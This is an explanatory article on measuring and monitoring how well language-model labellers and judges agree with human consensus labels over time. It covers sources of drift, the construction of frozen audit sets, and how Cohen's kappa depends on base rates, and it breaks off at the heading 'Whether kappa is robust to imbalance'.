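# Tracking agreement between language-model labels and human consensus over time with Cohen's kappa, intraclass correlation and Brier scores

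## Why language-model labels are checked against human labels more than once

Labelling, or annotation, means assigning a category, score or probability to each item in a collection, for example by grading essays or marking tweets as "hateful" or "not hateful". Researchers and companies used to pay people to do this, but many now use a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. The user writes a prompt that defines the labels, includes the item and restricts the answer to the permitted labels, so the model chooses a label by predicting the next word. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes language models used this way as flexible text classifiers. The model, its prompt and its settings together form a single instrument, the *labeller*, because changing any of them can change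 the labels.

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. A social scientist might use such labels to estimate what share of a platform's posts is hateful.

A labeller that grades another model's outputs is called a *judge*. In its GPT-5 safety evaluations, OpenAI uses judges to check whether responses contain anything its content policies class as unsafe. There are too many responses for people to read by hand. But using a judge makes the safety score depend on two models. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that the score can change when the judge does, even if the graded responses stay the same.

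The usual safeguard is to validate the labeller against people. Several people label a sample, and a majority vote, an average or an adjudicator turns their answers into one reference label per item, the *human consensus label*. The researchers then count how often the labeller matches it. Often a simpler human check stands in for this. *DailySafe* (2026), a test of how well models notice dangers in everyday conversations with images, uses Claude Opus 5.5 as its judge. The judge matched a manual assessment on 269 of 300 randomly drawn safety decisions, or 89.7%. (That figure comes after case-by-case inspection of the disagreements, which may flatter the judge a little.)

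An agreement figure describes one model version, with one prompt, in one period. In *OLAF*, a framework for annotation in software engineering, Imran and Zaman (2026) argue that researchers should treat a labeller as a measuring instrument and re-test it whenever its configuration changes. How much re-testing matters depends on how often the labeller changes and whether the user would notice.

### What can change between two runs

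*Drift* is a change over time in how the labeller labels the same items. The most obvious cause is a new model version. Users can call a model by a moving alias, such as "gpt-4o", or by a dated snapshot, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". The provider can replace the model behind an alias without any change to the user's code, and *LLM Code Smells* (2026) lists using an alias among common programming defects. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models for 18 months on the same task, predicting an electronic property of materials. It recorded one such replacement in November 2024, when an endpoint change shifted the prediction error sharply within a day.

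In the best-known early evidence, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved substantially differently. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides better evidence for labelling itself. It compared five pairs of older and newer models as essay graders, and the average score changed in all five, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that newer judges are not necessarily stricter.

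Some changes come without a new version name. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, and found three changes in the services behind them:

- Mistral's chatbot moved to a new interface, which the user saw mainly as a renamed option. Its stated confidence fell by about one point on a five-point scale and stayed there.
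- Claude Sonnet 5 reported a different knowledge cutoff on six days. On those days it also wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as having smaller effects.
- Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores on five days. Neither the interface nor the model's answers about itself gave any sign of a change.

These were consumer chat interfaces, where users cannot fix the model version, so hidden changes are probably more common than for a researcher who calls a dated snapshot. The questions also had no reference answers, such as human consensus labels, that would show whether the judgments got better or worse.

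Providers also retire models. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider restricted one of the twelve judges, Claude Sonnet 4, as a legacy model, so it graded all the Portuguese essays but none of the English ones. A project that loses its model this way has to switch to another, and the old model's validation does not carry over. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* had three frontier models rate how exposed occupations are to AI, using the same rubric and work tasks. Agreement was as low as 57%, and the average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models.

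Prompt edits are the cause users control most, and people tend to underestimate their effect. Reiter and colleagues kept the definitions of offensive language and hate speech constant and varied only the task format. Presenting tweets in batches of six instead of one at a time lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points, while asking the model to state its confidence raised it by 2.3 points. Across all 84 combinations of model and task format, the share of the same 3,000 tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

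Then there is randomness. A language model computes a raw score $z_t$ for every possible next word or word-piece $t$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{\exp(z_t/T)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(z_{t'}/T)}$$

The software then draws the answer from these probabilities. The temperature $T$ controls how random the draw is. At $T=1$, an answer with probability 0.7 comes up about seven times in ten. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring answer approaches 1, so users who want repeatable labels set $T$ to zero.

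A language model can give different answers to the same request. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) sent GPT-4o the same request 100 times, asking which of two business models, A or B, was more likely to succeed, based on a description of each. The probability it gave to A ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, and the range was just as wide at temperature zero. The researchers attribute this to hardware and floating-point arithmetic. Computers round intermediate results, and the rounding depends on the order of operations, which can vary with the machine and with how many requests it processes together.

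The demonstration covers one pair of texts and one model, and the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities across 100 queries is larger than the typical difference between two queries. "A" was the more probable answer every time, so a labeller that always takes the more probable label would have returned the same label for every query. For a borderline item, a spread of the same width around 0.5 would make the label change between queries. If the study uses the probability itself, the result changes even where the label stays the same.

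Using a model with open weights, which anybody can download and run, helps make labels reproducible only if the user also controls where the model runs. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie classified sentences from British party manifestos through a service that forwards requests to different hosting companies. They conclude that open weights and a temperature of zero do not guarantee reproducible labels in that setting.

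A model's performance may even vary with the time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance and Its Implications*, gave one fixed snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. They found no long-term trend, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in its average score. They suspect server load is the cause, though they did not observe it directly. Because they tested only one physics problem, the effect may not be the same size for labelling tweets.

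The last cause is that the texts can change while the labeller stays the same. They may contain new slang, discuss new events, or include new kinds of model output to grade. *Prompt Selection Matters* (2024) notes that a model might classify one set of tweets better than a more recent set that it has not seen in training. Re-labelling a fixed set of old items cannot reveal this, because those items have not changed.

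Drift is not inevitable. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) ran 14 labelling tasks with GPT-4 in April 2023 and again in November 2023, and found no significant change, with average accuracy rising by 0.007. The average could hide shifts in single tasks, but the result is a reason not to assume that every update makes the labels worse. The researchers learned that their labels had held up by running the tasks again.

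### Counting agreements and disagreements

Suppose a labeller sorts 100 items into positive and negative, say "unsafe" and "safe". By human consensus 50 are positive and 50 negative, so the *base rate*, the share of items that carry the positive label, is 50%. The labeller gets 80 right, and its 20 errors fall evenly on the two groups. A two-by-two table holds the whole result:

| | Consensus: positive | Consensus: negative |
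|---|---|---|
| Labeller: positive | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) |
| Labeller: negative | 10 (false negatives) | 40 (true negatives) |

*Raw agreement* is the share of all items on which the labeller and the consensus match, here (40 + 40)/100 = 80%. *Sensitivity* is the share of consensus positives that the labeller also labels positive, 40/50 = 80%. *Specificity* is the share of consensus negatives that the labeller also labels negative, 40/50 = 80%.

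Now suppose the provider updates the model and it becomes more likely to label items unsafe. It catches all 50 positives but wrongly flags 20 of the negatives. Raw agreement is still 80%, so anyone tracking only that measure would miss the change. Sensitivity has risen to 100%, specificity has dropped to 60%, and the labeller now marks 70 items as positive, up from 50. At least 20 items have changed label, so the *flip rate*, the share of items whose label differs between two runs, is at least 20%.

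Raw agreement is even less informative when one label is rare. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compares two judges on 400 responses to harmful requests. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, called 62 of them unsafe. A second judge, based on a DeepSeek model, agreed with Llama Guard on 361 of the 400, or 90.25%. Yet it flagged only 36 of the 62, a sensitivity of 58%, against a specificity of 96%. A judge that answered "safe" every time would have reached 84.5% agreement without reading anything. (With no human labels in the comparison, the table cannot settle which judge was wrong about the other 26.)

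In guidance reported by Lagonsin (2026) in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google also warns that a lenient judge looks accurate when most test items are valid, even though it misses the errors. *Prompt Selection Matters* gives a research example in which a labeller's only mistakes are to label Republican-leaning tweets as Democrat-leaning. Its overall accuracy can be high even though the estimated political balance is wrong.

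### Three statistics and a repeated check

Which summary statistic suits a check depends on the kind of label:

- For categories, Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what the label frequencies would produce by chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance.
- For numeric ratings, the intraclass correlation (ICC) measures the share of the variance that comes from differences between items and not from raters or error.
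- For probabilities, the Brier score measures the mean squared difference between the stated probability of a label and the outcome, coded 0 or 1, so that lower is better.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Reiter and colleagues found a median kappa of 0.91 between repeated runs of the same labeller (using a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels), 0.76 between task formats, and 0.54 between the labeller and the human majority. A labeller can therefore be highly consistent with itself and still agree only moderately with people, so a check needs the human labels as well as the old run.

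Camuffo and colleagues set out a monitoring procedure that comes down to four steps:

1. Baseline. Researchers freeze a set of items with human consensus labels, the *audit set*, run the labeller on it and record the agreement, along with the model version, prompt and settings.
2. Re-run. They label the same items again whenever the provider, version, numerical precision or decoding settings change, and at regular intervals in a long study, for instance quarterly. Imran and Zaman add prompt changes to the triggers.
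3. Comparison. They compute the same statistics and subtract the baseline values.
4. Decision. Limits fixed before the check determine whether the labeller stays in use, needs investigation or has to go.

Re-running the audit set at regular intervals can catch changes that users don't know about. Vasilyev found two changes in the Claude models and traced neither to an announcement, so a user who re-ran the set only after known changes would have missed both. He also found that two runs on the same day, with the items in the same order, differed less than runs on consecutive days, when he had reshuffled the list. He thinks the reshuffling is the most likely reason, so if several items share a prompt, the re-run should keep their order. Running the baseline more than once also helps, because the differences between those runs show how much the agreement varies when nobody has changed anything.

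## The audit set and the human consensus behind it

Comparing a later run with the baseline requires the same items and the same human labels. Camuffo and colleagues describe how to build an audit set that meets this requirement. In their example, a project scores 500 transcripts of earnings calls, in which company managers discuss results with investors, for "strategic clarity" on a scale from 1 to 5. The audit set contains 100 of these transcripts. Its size depends on sampling error, which is covered in a separate section.

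### Choosing the items and freezing them

Camuffo and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, dividing the corpus into groups and drawing from each, so that every label is about as common in the audit set as in the corpus. The set should also cover the corpus's range of text lengths, genres and dates. About 60% of the items should be typical cases with an obvious label, 30% borderline cases on which people might disagree, and 10% edge cases that test the limits of the definitions. In the earnings-call example, 30 transcripts lie near a boundary between labels, such as 2 and 3, and 10 are unusual, such as those that are full of jargon or extremely short.

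Borderline items belong in the audit set because their labels are the most likely to change. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), 13 language models and three doctoral students (the paper's authors) labelled texts from 14 political-science studies. For most of the models, small changes to the prompt altered the labels more on texts the students had disagreed on. If an audit set contained only easy items, agreement could be near perfect even while the labeller drifted on difficult ones.

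Two experts then label every item independently, and adjudication settles their disagreements. In the example, the kappa between the two experts is 0.72. Camuffo and colleagues recommend this step but do not require it, because a re-run can show that the model's labels have changed even without human labels.

The audit set should exclude items used to develop the prompt, because the labeller will do better on items the prompt was adjusted to get right than on new text. The definition in *Who Drifted* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor judges, requires the items to be held out, drawn before monitoring starts and never used for calibration.

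After that, nobody edits the file, even to correct a plainly wrong label, because the correction alone would change the agreement. A revised set gets a new name, and Camuffo and colleagues would discard all comparisons with the old one. They also store a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so anyone can confirm before a re-run that the file is the original.

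They also list a change of hardware as a trigger for a re-run, for projects that run the model themselves. Each re-run goes into a log with its date, its trigger, the baseline kappa, the new kappa and the decision. In the earnings-call example, the labeller's kappa with the consensus falls from 0.61 in August 2025 to 0.58 after a model update in October, and to 0.53 after a change of numerical precision in November.

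### Matching the corpus or balancing the labels

The worked example takes 20 transcripts at each of the five score levels. Few real corpora would split so evenly, so the example departs from the advice on label proportions, though there are good reasons for either choice.

Suppose 5% of a corpus is positive, and the labeller has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. A proportional audit set of 100 items contains five positives. Its raw agreement should be near 94%, the same as in the corpus, but one changed label among the positives moves its sensitivity by 20 percentage points. A balanced set of 100 has 50 positives, so it measures sensitivity much more precisely, and one changed label moves the estimate by only 2 points. Its raw agreement is 87.5%, which doesn't match the corpus, but the user can recover the corpus figure by weighting sensitivity and specificity by the real proportions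 of positives and negatives: 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 95% ≈ 94%.

Over-sampling difficult items has a similar effect. If 40% of the audit set but only 15% of the corpus is borderline or unusual, the set will probably understate agreement and may exaggerate a change. Zhang and Yang compared a partly hand-picked audit set with a more ordinary sample. When Gemma 4 replaced Gemma 3 as a judge of research proposals, scores became stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on 48 audit items, half of them picked for being clearly sound or clearly flawed. On 220 proposals sampled without regard to their flaws, the shift was 0.11, and its confidence interval included zero. For an update of another model, Qwen, the two sets gave nearly the same result (0.31 and 0.33, towards leniency). A hand-picked set is therefore useful for detecting a change, but the size of the change needs checking on ordinary items.

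Balancing is also difficult in practice, because drawing 20 items per level requires already knowing each item's level. When Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) built a 100-item set of maths-tutoring dialogues for *Agreement Is Not Validity*, they used a language model's provisional labels to over-sample three kinds of student error that are hard to tell apart. After people had labelled the items, one of the three kinds had 45 items and the other two had six each. A project that needs a minimum number of items per label should therefore have people label more items than it plans to keep, then use the human labels to choose the final set.

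### Frozen items or fresh ones

Instead of using a frozen set, people can label a fresh sample of current items in each period. *Who Drifted* argues for freezing because the items and their labels stay the same, so only a change in the judge can change the score. However, as mentioned earlier, a frozen set doesn't show how well the judge labels new texts.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured how much a fixed judge's errors can vary with the agent it evaluates. The judges decided whether coding agents, programs that use a language model to repair software, had fixed 250 reported faults, and software tests supplied the right answer. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, wrongly accepted 2% of the failed repairs from one agent and 69% of those from another. Across 35 agents, the judges tended to accept a larger share of the failed repairs from more capable agents (the average rank correlation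 was 0.82). In one comparison, a new configuration scored 0.4 points lower than its predecessor on the tests but 9.6 points higher when GPT-6 Sol judged it.

A team that upgrades its agent but keeps its judge could therefore end up with a less accurate judge while the judge's results on the frozen items stay the same. The correlation does not prove that improving an agent causes this, and the strongest agents had few failures to count. But Li also tried correcting the new version's judged success rate with error rates measured on the old version's outputs, and the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Measuring the judge's current error rate requires labels on current outputs.

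If agreement on fresh samples falls from 85% to 80% between two quarters, the labeller may have changed, the new texts may be harder, or the new annotators may apply the definitions differently. The sample alone is not enough to tell these causes apart. Fresh samples also require paying annotators for every round.

| What has changed | Agreement on the frozen set | Agreement on a fresh sample |
|---|---|---|
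| The labeller treats the same texts differently | Can change | Can change |
| The texts are new or harder | Stays the same | Can change |
| People apply the definitions differently | Stays the same | Can change |

If agreement falls on the fresh sample but not on the frozen set, this suggests that the texts or the annotators have changed. Mixing some frozen items into the annotators' new batch helps to show which, because their answers can then be compared with the old consensus.

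### Turning several answers into one label

The human consensus label depends on the rule that produces it. Li, Zirikly and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, show how much. Three psychiatrists read 77 clinical notes and rated each patient's depression from 1 to 7. The researchers then compared three labellers with three versions of the consensus, using weighted kappa, which treats a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a distant one:

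| Consensus rule | Notes | GPT-4o, no examples in the prompt | GPT-4o, six examples | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three ratings | 77 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Score given by at least two psychiatrists | 68 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Score given by all three | 22 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings keeps all 77 notes. The majority rule drops the nine on which all three differed, and the unanimous rule drops 55, keeping the ones that people found easiest. Llama 4 ranks last under every rule. The order of the two GPT-4o prompts changes with the rule, but the differences are far too small to mean anything with so few notes.

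For tracking, keeping the same consensus rule matters more than which rule is chosen. Switching from the majority to the average raises GPT-4o's kappa by 0.06 without changing any of its labels. That increase is twice the size of the drop after the model update in the earnings-call example.

Adjudication is a fourth route, and the usual one when there are only two annotators. In the tutoring study, two raters disagreed on 29 of the 100 items and settled them in about 90 minutes by going back to the transcripts and the codebook (the written definitions of the labels). They did this without seeing the models' answers. Adjudicators who know which label the labeller chose may favour that label, which would inflate the measured agreement.

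### Human agreement as a yardstick

A labeller's score is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. The psychiatrists' pairwise kappas were 0.77 to 0.78. GPT-4o's kappa with their average was higher, at 0.85, but this does not establish that it outperformed them. Li and colleagues say that comparing with an average may inflate kappa, and they treat the result as an upper bound.

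Suppose each item has one right label out of two, and three people and a labeller each find it 85% of the time, with independent mistakes. Any two of the people then agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of items. The majority of the three is right on 93.9% of items, so the labeller matches it on 0.85 × 0.939 + 0.15 × 0.061 ≈ 81%. The labeller appears to beat the people by six points, although it is no better than any of them, because it is compared with the majority, which is more accurate than one person. The fair comparison is between the labeller and one person, on how well each matches the *other* people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns this into a statistical test by leaving out each annotator in turn.

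The same numbers give a ceiling on agreement, because even a perfect labeller would match the majority on only 93.9% of items and a single person on only 85%. A higher score would be suspicious, since the labeller would have to be reproducing people's mistakes.

Passing or failing a comparison with human annotators is also weak evidence about a labeller when the humans hardly agree with each other. The Alternative Annotator Test comes with a warning that weak annotators can let a poor model pass. In simulations for a related test, *AltRA-Test* (2026) found that a labeller answering at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and it recommends requiring at least 0.2. Human agreement was close to these levels in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* by He, Leng and colleagues (2025). They replaced one annotator at a time with GPT-4o mini and tested whether the group's agreement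 stayed the same, within a small margin, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for any number of annotators. The model passed for film ratings, where human alpha was 0.20, and failed for the truthfulness of political statements, where it was 0.10. Replacing one annotator of the statements with random labels lowered alpha only to 0.09.

Dropping the items on which people disagree can raise a model's score. Nakamura and colleagues took pairs of their three students and compared the models with the third. In the seven studies with better human agreement, the models matched the third student on about 89% of the texts where the pair agreed and 66% of those where it did not. At those rates, if 30% of a set were contested, overall agreement would be about 82%, and deleting the contested items would raise it to 89%. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026),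 which used five annotators per conversation turn, also found that its judge did better where people agreed more. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items, so keeping only unanimous items would have discarded most of the data.

Dropping contested items from an audit set weakens the audit, because they are the most sensitive to a change in the prompt. It is better to keep them and report agreement separately for clear and contested items. However, Camuffo and colleagues advise against using language models at all where experts disagree for substantive reasons and the right answer is truly uncertain.

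### Agreement without validity

Even high agreement doesn't show that the labels are valid, i.e. that they measure what they are supposed to. The tutoring study shows this most clearly for agreement among models. Each of its 100 items is a piece of dialogue that ends in a student's wrong or incomplete answer. The labeller chooses one of five reasons for the failure, such as a "conceptual gap" (a wrong mathematical idea) or a "procedural slip" (the right method, badly carried out), or says that the dialogue doesn't give enough information to decide. Cohn and colleagues gave the same codebook and examples to GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5.

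The models' kappas with one another were 0.76 to 0.78, but their kappas with the human consensus were 0.52 to 0.60. A majority vote of the three models did no better, at 0.57. Whatever the human label was, the models' most common mistake was to answer "conceptual gap". People judged 21 of the 100 items impossible to diagnose, while each model did so for only 9 or 10. In one case the recording ended while the student was in the middle of a calculation, and all three models still diagnosed a conceptual gap.

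A panel of models therefore cannot replace the human consensus in an audit set. But the human reference in this study is far from perfect. The two raters' kappa was 0.59 before they adjudicated, and the transcripts left out the student's written work and tone of voice. Human raters who use the same codebook and transcript can also misread the transcript in the same way.

How much of a labeller's error comes from the labeller, and how much from a task with no clear answer? Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, tried to split the two on four education tasks with ordered labels. They gave a second pair of people, who had not helped to make the reference labels, the same instructions as the model. They counted how often these people missed the reference by one level (a boundary error) and how often by two or more (a conceptual error).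 If the people make a given type of error on a share $h$ of items and the model on a share $m$, the part of the model's error that they attribute to the task is

$$\frac{h}{h+m}\cdot m$$

and the rest counts as the model's own. With $h$ = 20% and $m$ = 30%, the task accounts for 12 points and the model for 18. Going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 reduced the model's part, while the task's part changed by less than one point on every task. Better prompts had much the same effect. Xu and colleagues conclude that ambiguity sets a bound on agreement, and that pushing past it risks teaching the labeller the annotators' noise.

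The conclusion is plausible, but it follows partly from how the formula is built. If the model in the example improves from 30% errors to 20%, the task's part falls only from 12 points to 10, so most of any improvement is counted as the model's. The formula also doesn't account for whether people and models err on the *same* items. Nakamura and colleagues checked this item by item and found that the 13 models disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts that had split the students. This is better evidence than the formula that some of the difficulty lies in the texts and the instructions.

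They also argue that when a model and a person differ, the human label should not automatically be assumed correct. Their students had no training on the tasks and never discussed difficult cases, so a well-trained team might expose more real model errors. Still, the argument weakens the case for treating a consensus label as the truth.

Tracking can survive this, because it needs less than the truth. Suppose there are two possible labels, a share $e$ of the reference labels is wrong, and the labeller is right on a share $a$ of items, with its mistakes independent of those in the reference. The measured agreement is

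$$A = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

If 10% of the reference labels are wrong, a fall in the labeller's real accuracy from 90% to 80% appears as a fall in agreement from 82% to 74%. Agreement is several points lower than real accuracy and falls slightly less, by 8 points instead of 10, but it still shows that the labeller has become less accurate.

The human consensus can be wrong when annotators' errors are not independent. If most annotators missed a kind of sarcasm and the new model version catches it, agreement falls even though the model's labels have improved. A fall in agreement therefore shows only that the labels now differ more from the human consensus. To decide whether they have got worse, somebody has to read the items whose labels changed, preferably without knowing which version gave which label.

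### When consensus labels go stale

A frozen label can also become wrong after everyone has agreed on it, and this happens fastest when labels depend on facts. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that 24% to 64% of the time-sensitive questions in the published language-model test sets it checked, depending on the set, had out-of-date answers by July 2025. The old answer keys marked some correct responses as wrong. On an audit set for a judge of factual accuracy, a model with more recent knowledge would lose agreement on the items it had learned to label correctly.

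Labels also become outdated when the definition changes. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one of their 14 studies, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and the same students labelled the same texts again. The students' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some of that rise may be practice, since they had seen the texts before, but most of the recent models also moved closer to the students. Scoring a labeller that follows the new codebook against the old labels, which were based on vaguer definitions, would make an improvement in the instructions look like drift.

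The consensus labels remain usable after edits to the prompt's wording or layout, and one use of an audit set is to test such edits. If an edit changes what a label *means*, people have to label the items again, which creates a new audit set. Running the current labeller on the new set before changing anything else provides a baseline for that set.

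## Cohen's kappa and its dependence on base rates

Two people who label items at random can still agree on most of them. If each calls 90% of the items safe without reading any, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to correct for this chance agreement. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, lists kappa among the most commonly used measures for categorical labels.

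### From raw agreement to kappa

Let $P_o$ be the share of items on which the labeller and the human consensus agree, and $P_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa, the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible, is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

To work out $P_e$, Cohen assumed that both sides keep their own label frequencies but choose each label independently of the other side. If the consensus is positive for a share $b$ of the items (the base rate) and the labeller for a share $q$, both choose positive on $bq$ of the items and both choose negative on $(1-b)(1-q)$, so

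$$P_e = bq + (1-b)(1-q)$$

In the 100-item example from the first section, the consensus and the labeller each have 50 positives, so $P_e$ is 0.50. Raw agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

After the model update in that example, the labeller caught all 50 positives but also flagged 20 negatives, and raw agreement was still 80%. Chance agreement is still 0.50 (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3), so kappa stays at 0.60 and doesn't reflect the change either. Scott's pi, an older, related statistic that *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* presents alongside kappa, computes chance agreement from the average of the two positive rates. It would fall to 0.58, a drop too small to signal the change.

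### The same labeller at different base rates

Kappa can also change when the labeller hasn't. To see why, write it in terms of sensitivity ($Se$) and specificity ($Sp$). The labeller and the consensus agree on a share $b\,Se$ of the items as positives and $(1-b)Sp$ as negatives. The labeller's positive rate is

$$q = b\,Se + (1-b)(1-Sp)$$

Subtracting chance agreement from each kind of agreement gives the same amount twice:

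$$b\,Se - bq = b(1-b)(Se+Sp-1)$$

$$(1-b)Sp - (1-b)(1-q) = b(1-b)(Se+Sp-1)$$

Their sum is the numerator of kappa. The denominator, $1-P_e$, works out as $b+q-2bq$, so

$$\kappa = \frac{2b(1-b)(Se+Sp-1)}{b+q-2bq}$$

When the base rate is 50%, or when the labeller's positive rate equals the base rate, kappa reduces to $Se+Sp-1$. Kappa stays at 0.60 in the example because 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 and 1.0 + 0.6 − 1 both equal 0.60.

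Now take a labeller with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% and change only the base rate:

| Base rate | Items labelled positive | Share of those that are right | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 30% | 34% | 79% | 90% | 56% | 0.77 |
| 20% | 26% | 69% | 90% | 64% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 90% | 76% | 0.59 |
| 5% | 14% | 32% | 90% | 82% | 0.43 |
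| 1% | 11% | 8% | 90% | 88% | 0.14 |

The labeller makes errors at the same rate in every row. But at a base rate of 1% there are so many negatives that its false positives outnumber its true positives by eleven to one, and kappa falls to 0.14.

Kappa's dependence on the base rate matters most for fresh samples. Suppose hateful posts make up 30% of one quarter's sample and 20% of the next. Kappa falls from 0.77 to 0.72 with no change in the labeller, a larger drop than the 0.03 that followed a real model update in the earnings-call example. A frozen audit set avoids the problem because its consensus labels, and so its base rate, stay the same. The labeller's positive rate can then change only if it assigns different labels.

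Even with a frozen set, the choice of base rate affects which errors kappa responds to. At a base rate of 50%, losing five points of either sensitivity or specificity lowers this labeller's kappa by 0.05. At 5%, the loss of specificity lowers it by 0.11 and the loss of sensitivity by only 0.02. On an audit set with few positives, kappa therefore mostly tracks false alarms, and a team worried about missed positives could watch it for months without noticing an increase in them.

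Kappas from two audit sets with different base rates are not comparable either. The labeller in the previous section, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, would have a kappa of 0.75 on the balanced set and 0.55 on the set that matched its corpus.

### Two paradoxes and a missing label

In 1990 Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa. The first, shown in the table, is that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement because one label dominates. The second is that, at the same raw agreement, kappa can be higher when the two sides use the labels at different rates than when their rates match.

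Suppose 20 of 100 audit items are positive. A labeller that flags 20 items and gets 10 of them right has a raw agreement of 80% and a kappa of 0.38. If an update makes it flag 40 items, including all 20 positives, raw agreement is still 80%, but kappa rises to 0.55. The update may be an improvement for a safety filter, where a miss does more harm than a false alarm. For a researcher estimating how common hate speech is, it is much worse, because the estimate rises from 20%, which matches the human labels, to 40%.

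A labeller that assigns the same label to everything has a kappa of 0 at any base rate (unless the consensus uses only that label too), because its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was 0.000 on parts of the data where one of two human annotators chose the common label every time.

If both sides assign the same single label to every item, chance agreement is 100% and the formula for kappa becomes 0/0. *Whose Safety?* (2026) treats kappa as undefined for a set of papers that all carry the same label by design, and reports other measures instead. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) lists a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which two raters agreed on all 14 items. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 whenever both labels occur, so this 0.00 must stand for an undefined value. A tracking script needs an explicit rule for this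 case, because otherwise perfect agreement on a set with no positives could set off an alarm.

Selecting items by the labeller's own output causes a similar problem. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examines a judge of model-written database queries. The judge's kappa was 0.42 on 200 random cases and 0.04 on 234 cases that it had flagged. Its labels hardly vary on cases chosen because it flagged them, and that alone pushes kappa towards zero, so the lower figure is weak support for the paper's conclusion that the judge is at chance on hard cases. The share of flags that were false, 148 of 234, is more informative.

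### High agreement beside low kappa

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate records of AI agents working on scientific problems, marking details such as which steps were hypotheses or tests and how the steps were connected. Three experts then reviewed the annotations in 25 of these records. Pairs of experts agreed on 92.6% of the annotations, but the overall kappa was only 0.067. The researchers attribute the low kappa to the dominance of the label "correct" and prefer an adjusted kappa, PABAK, which was 0.853.

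The results for single pairs suggest a less comfortable reading. One expert accepted 92.8% of 543 step annotations and another accepted 99.3% of 542, so they rejected about 39 and 4. The two agreed with each other on 92.1%, which leaves 43 disagreements. Since 39 + 4 = 43, they did not reject a single annotation in common. Their kappa of −0.014 is an accurate summary of how well they agreed on *which* annotations were wrong. The high PABAK for this pair, 0.841, reflects the fact that both accepted nearly everything. (With only four rejections from one of them, nobody can tell whether that expert overlooked errors or the other was too strict.)

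Raw agreement and kappa can also rank two labels in opposite orders. In *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o sort 327 spoken nursing notes into fields, once from automatic transcripts and once from human ones, and compared which fields it filled. Both sets of labels come from the same model, so the comparison measures consistency and not accuracy. The "action" field had lower agreement than the "data" field (88.4% versus 95.4%) but higher kappa (0.75 versus 0.66).

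Rearranging the definition of kappa recovers the chance agreement from such published figures:

$$P_e = \frac{P_o-\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

Expected chance agreement is about 86.5% for "data" and 53.5% for "action". The model achieved 8.9 of the 13.5 percentage points available beyond chance on "data", and 34.9 of the 46.5 on "action". Which field is more reliable depends on how the labels are used. A nurse reading the notes would find fewer discrepancies in the data field, but someone searching for the unusual notes, probably the few without any data, should trust that field less.

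### Whether kappa is robust to imbalance

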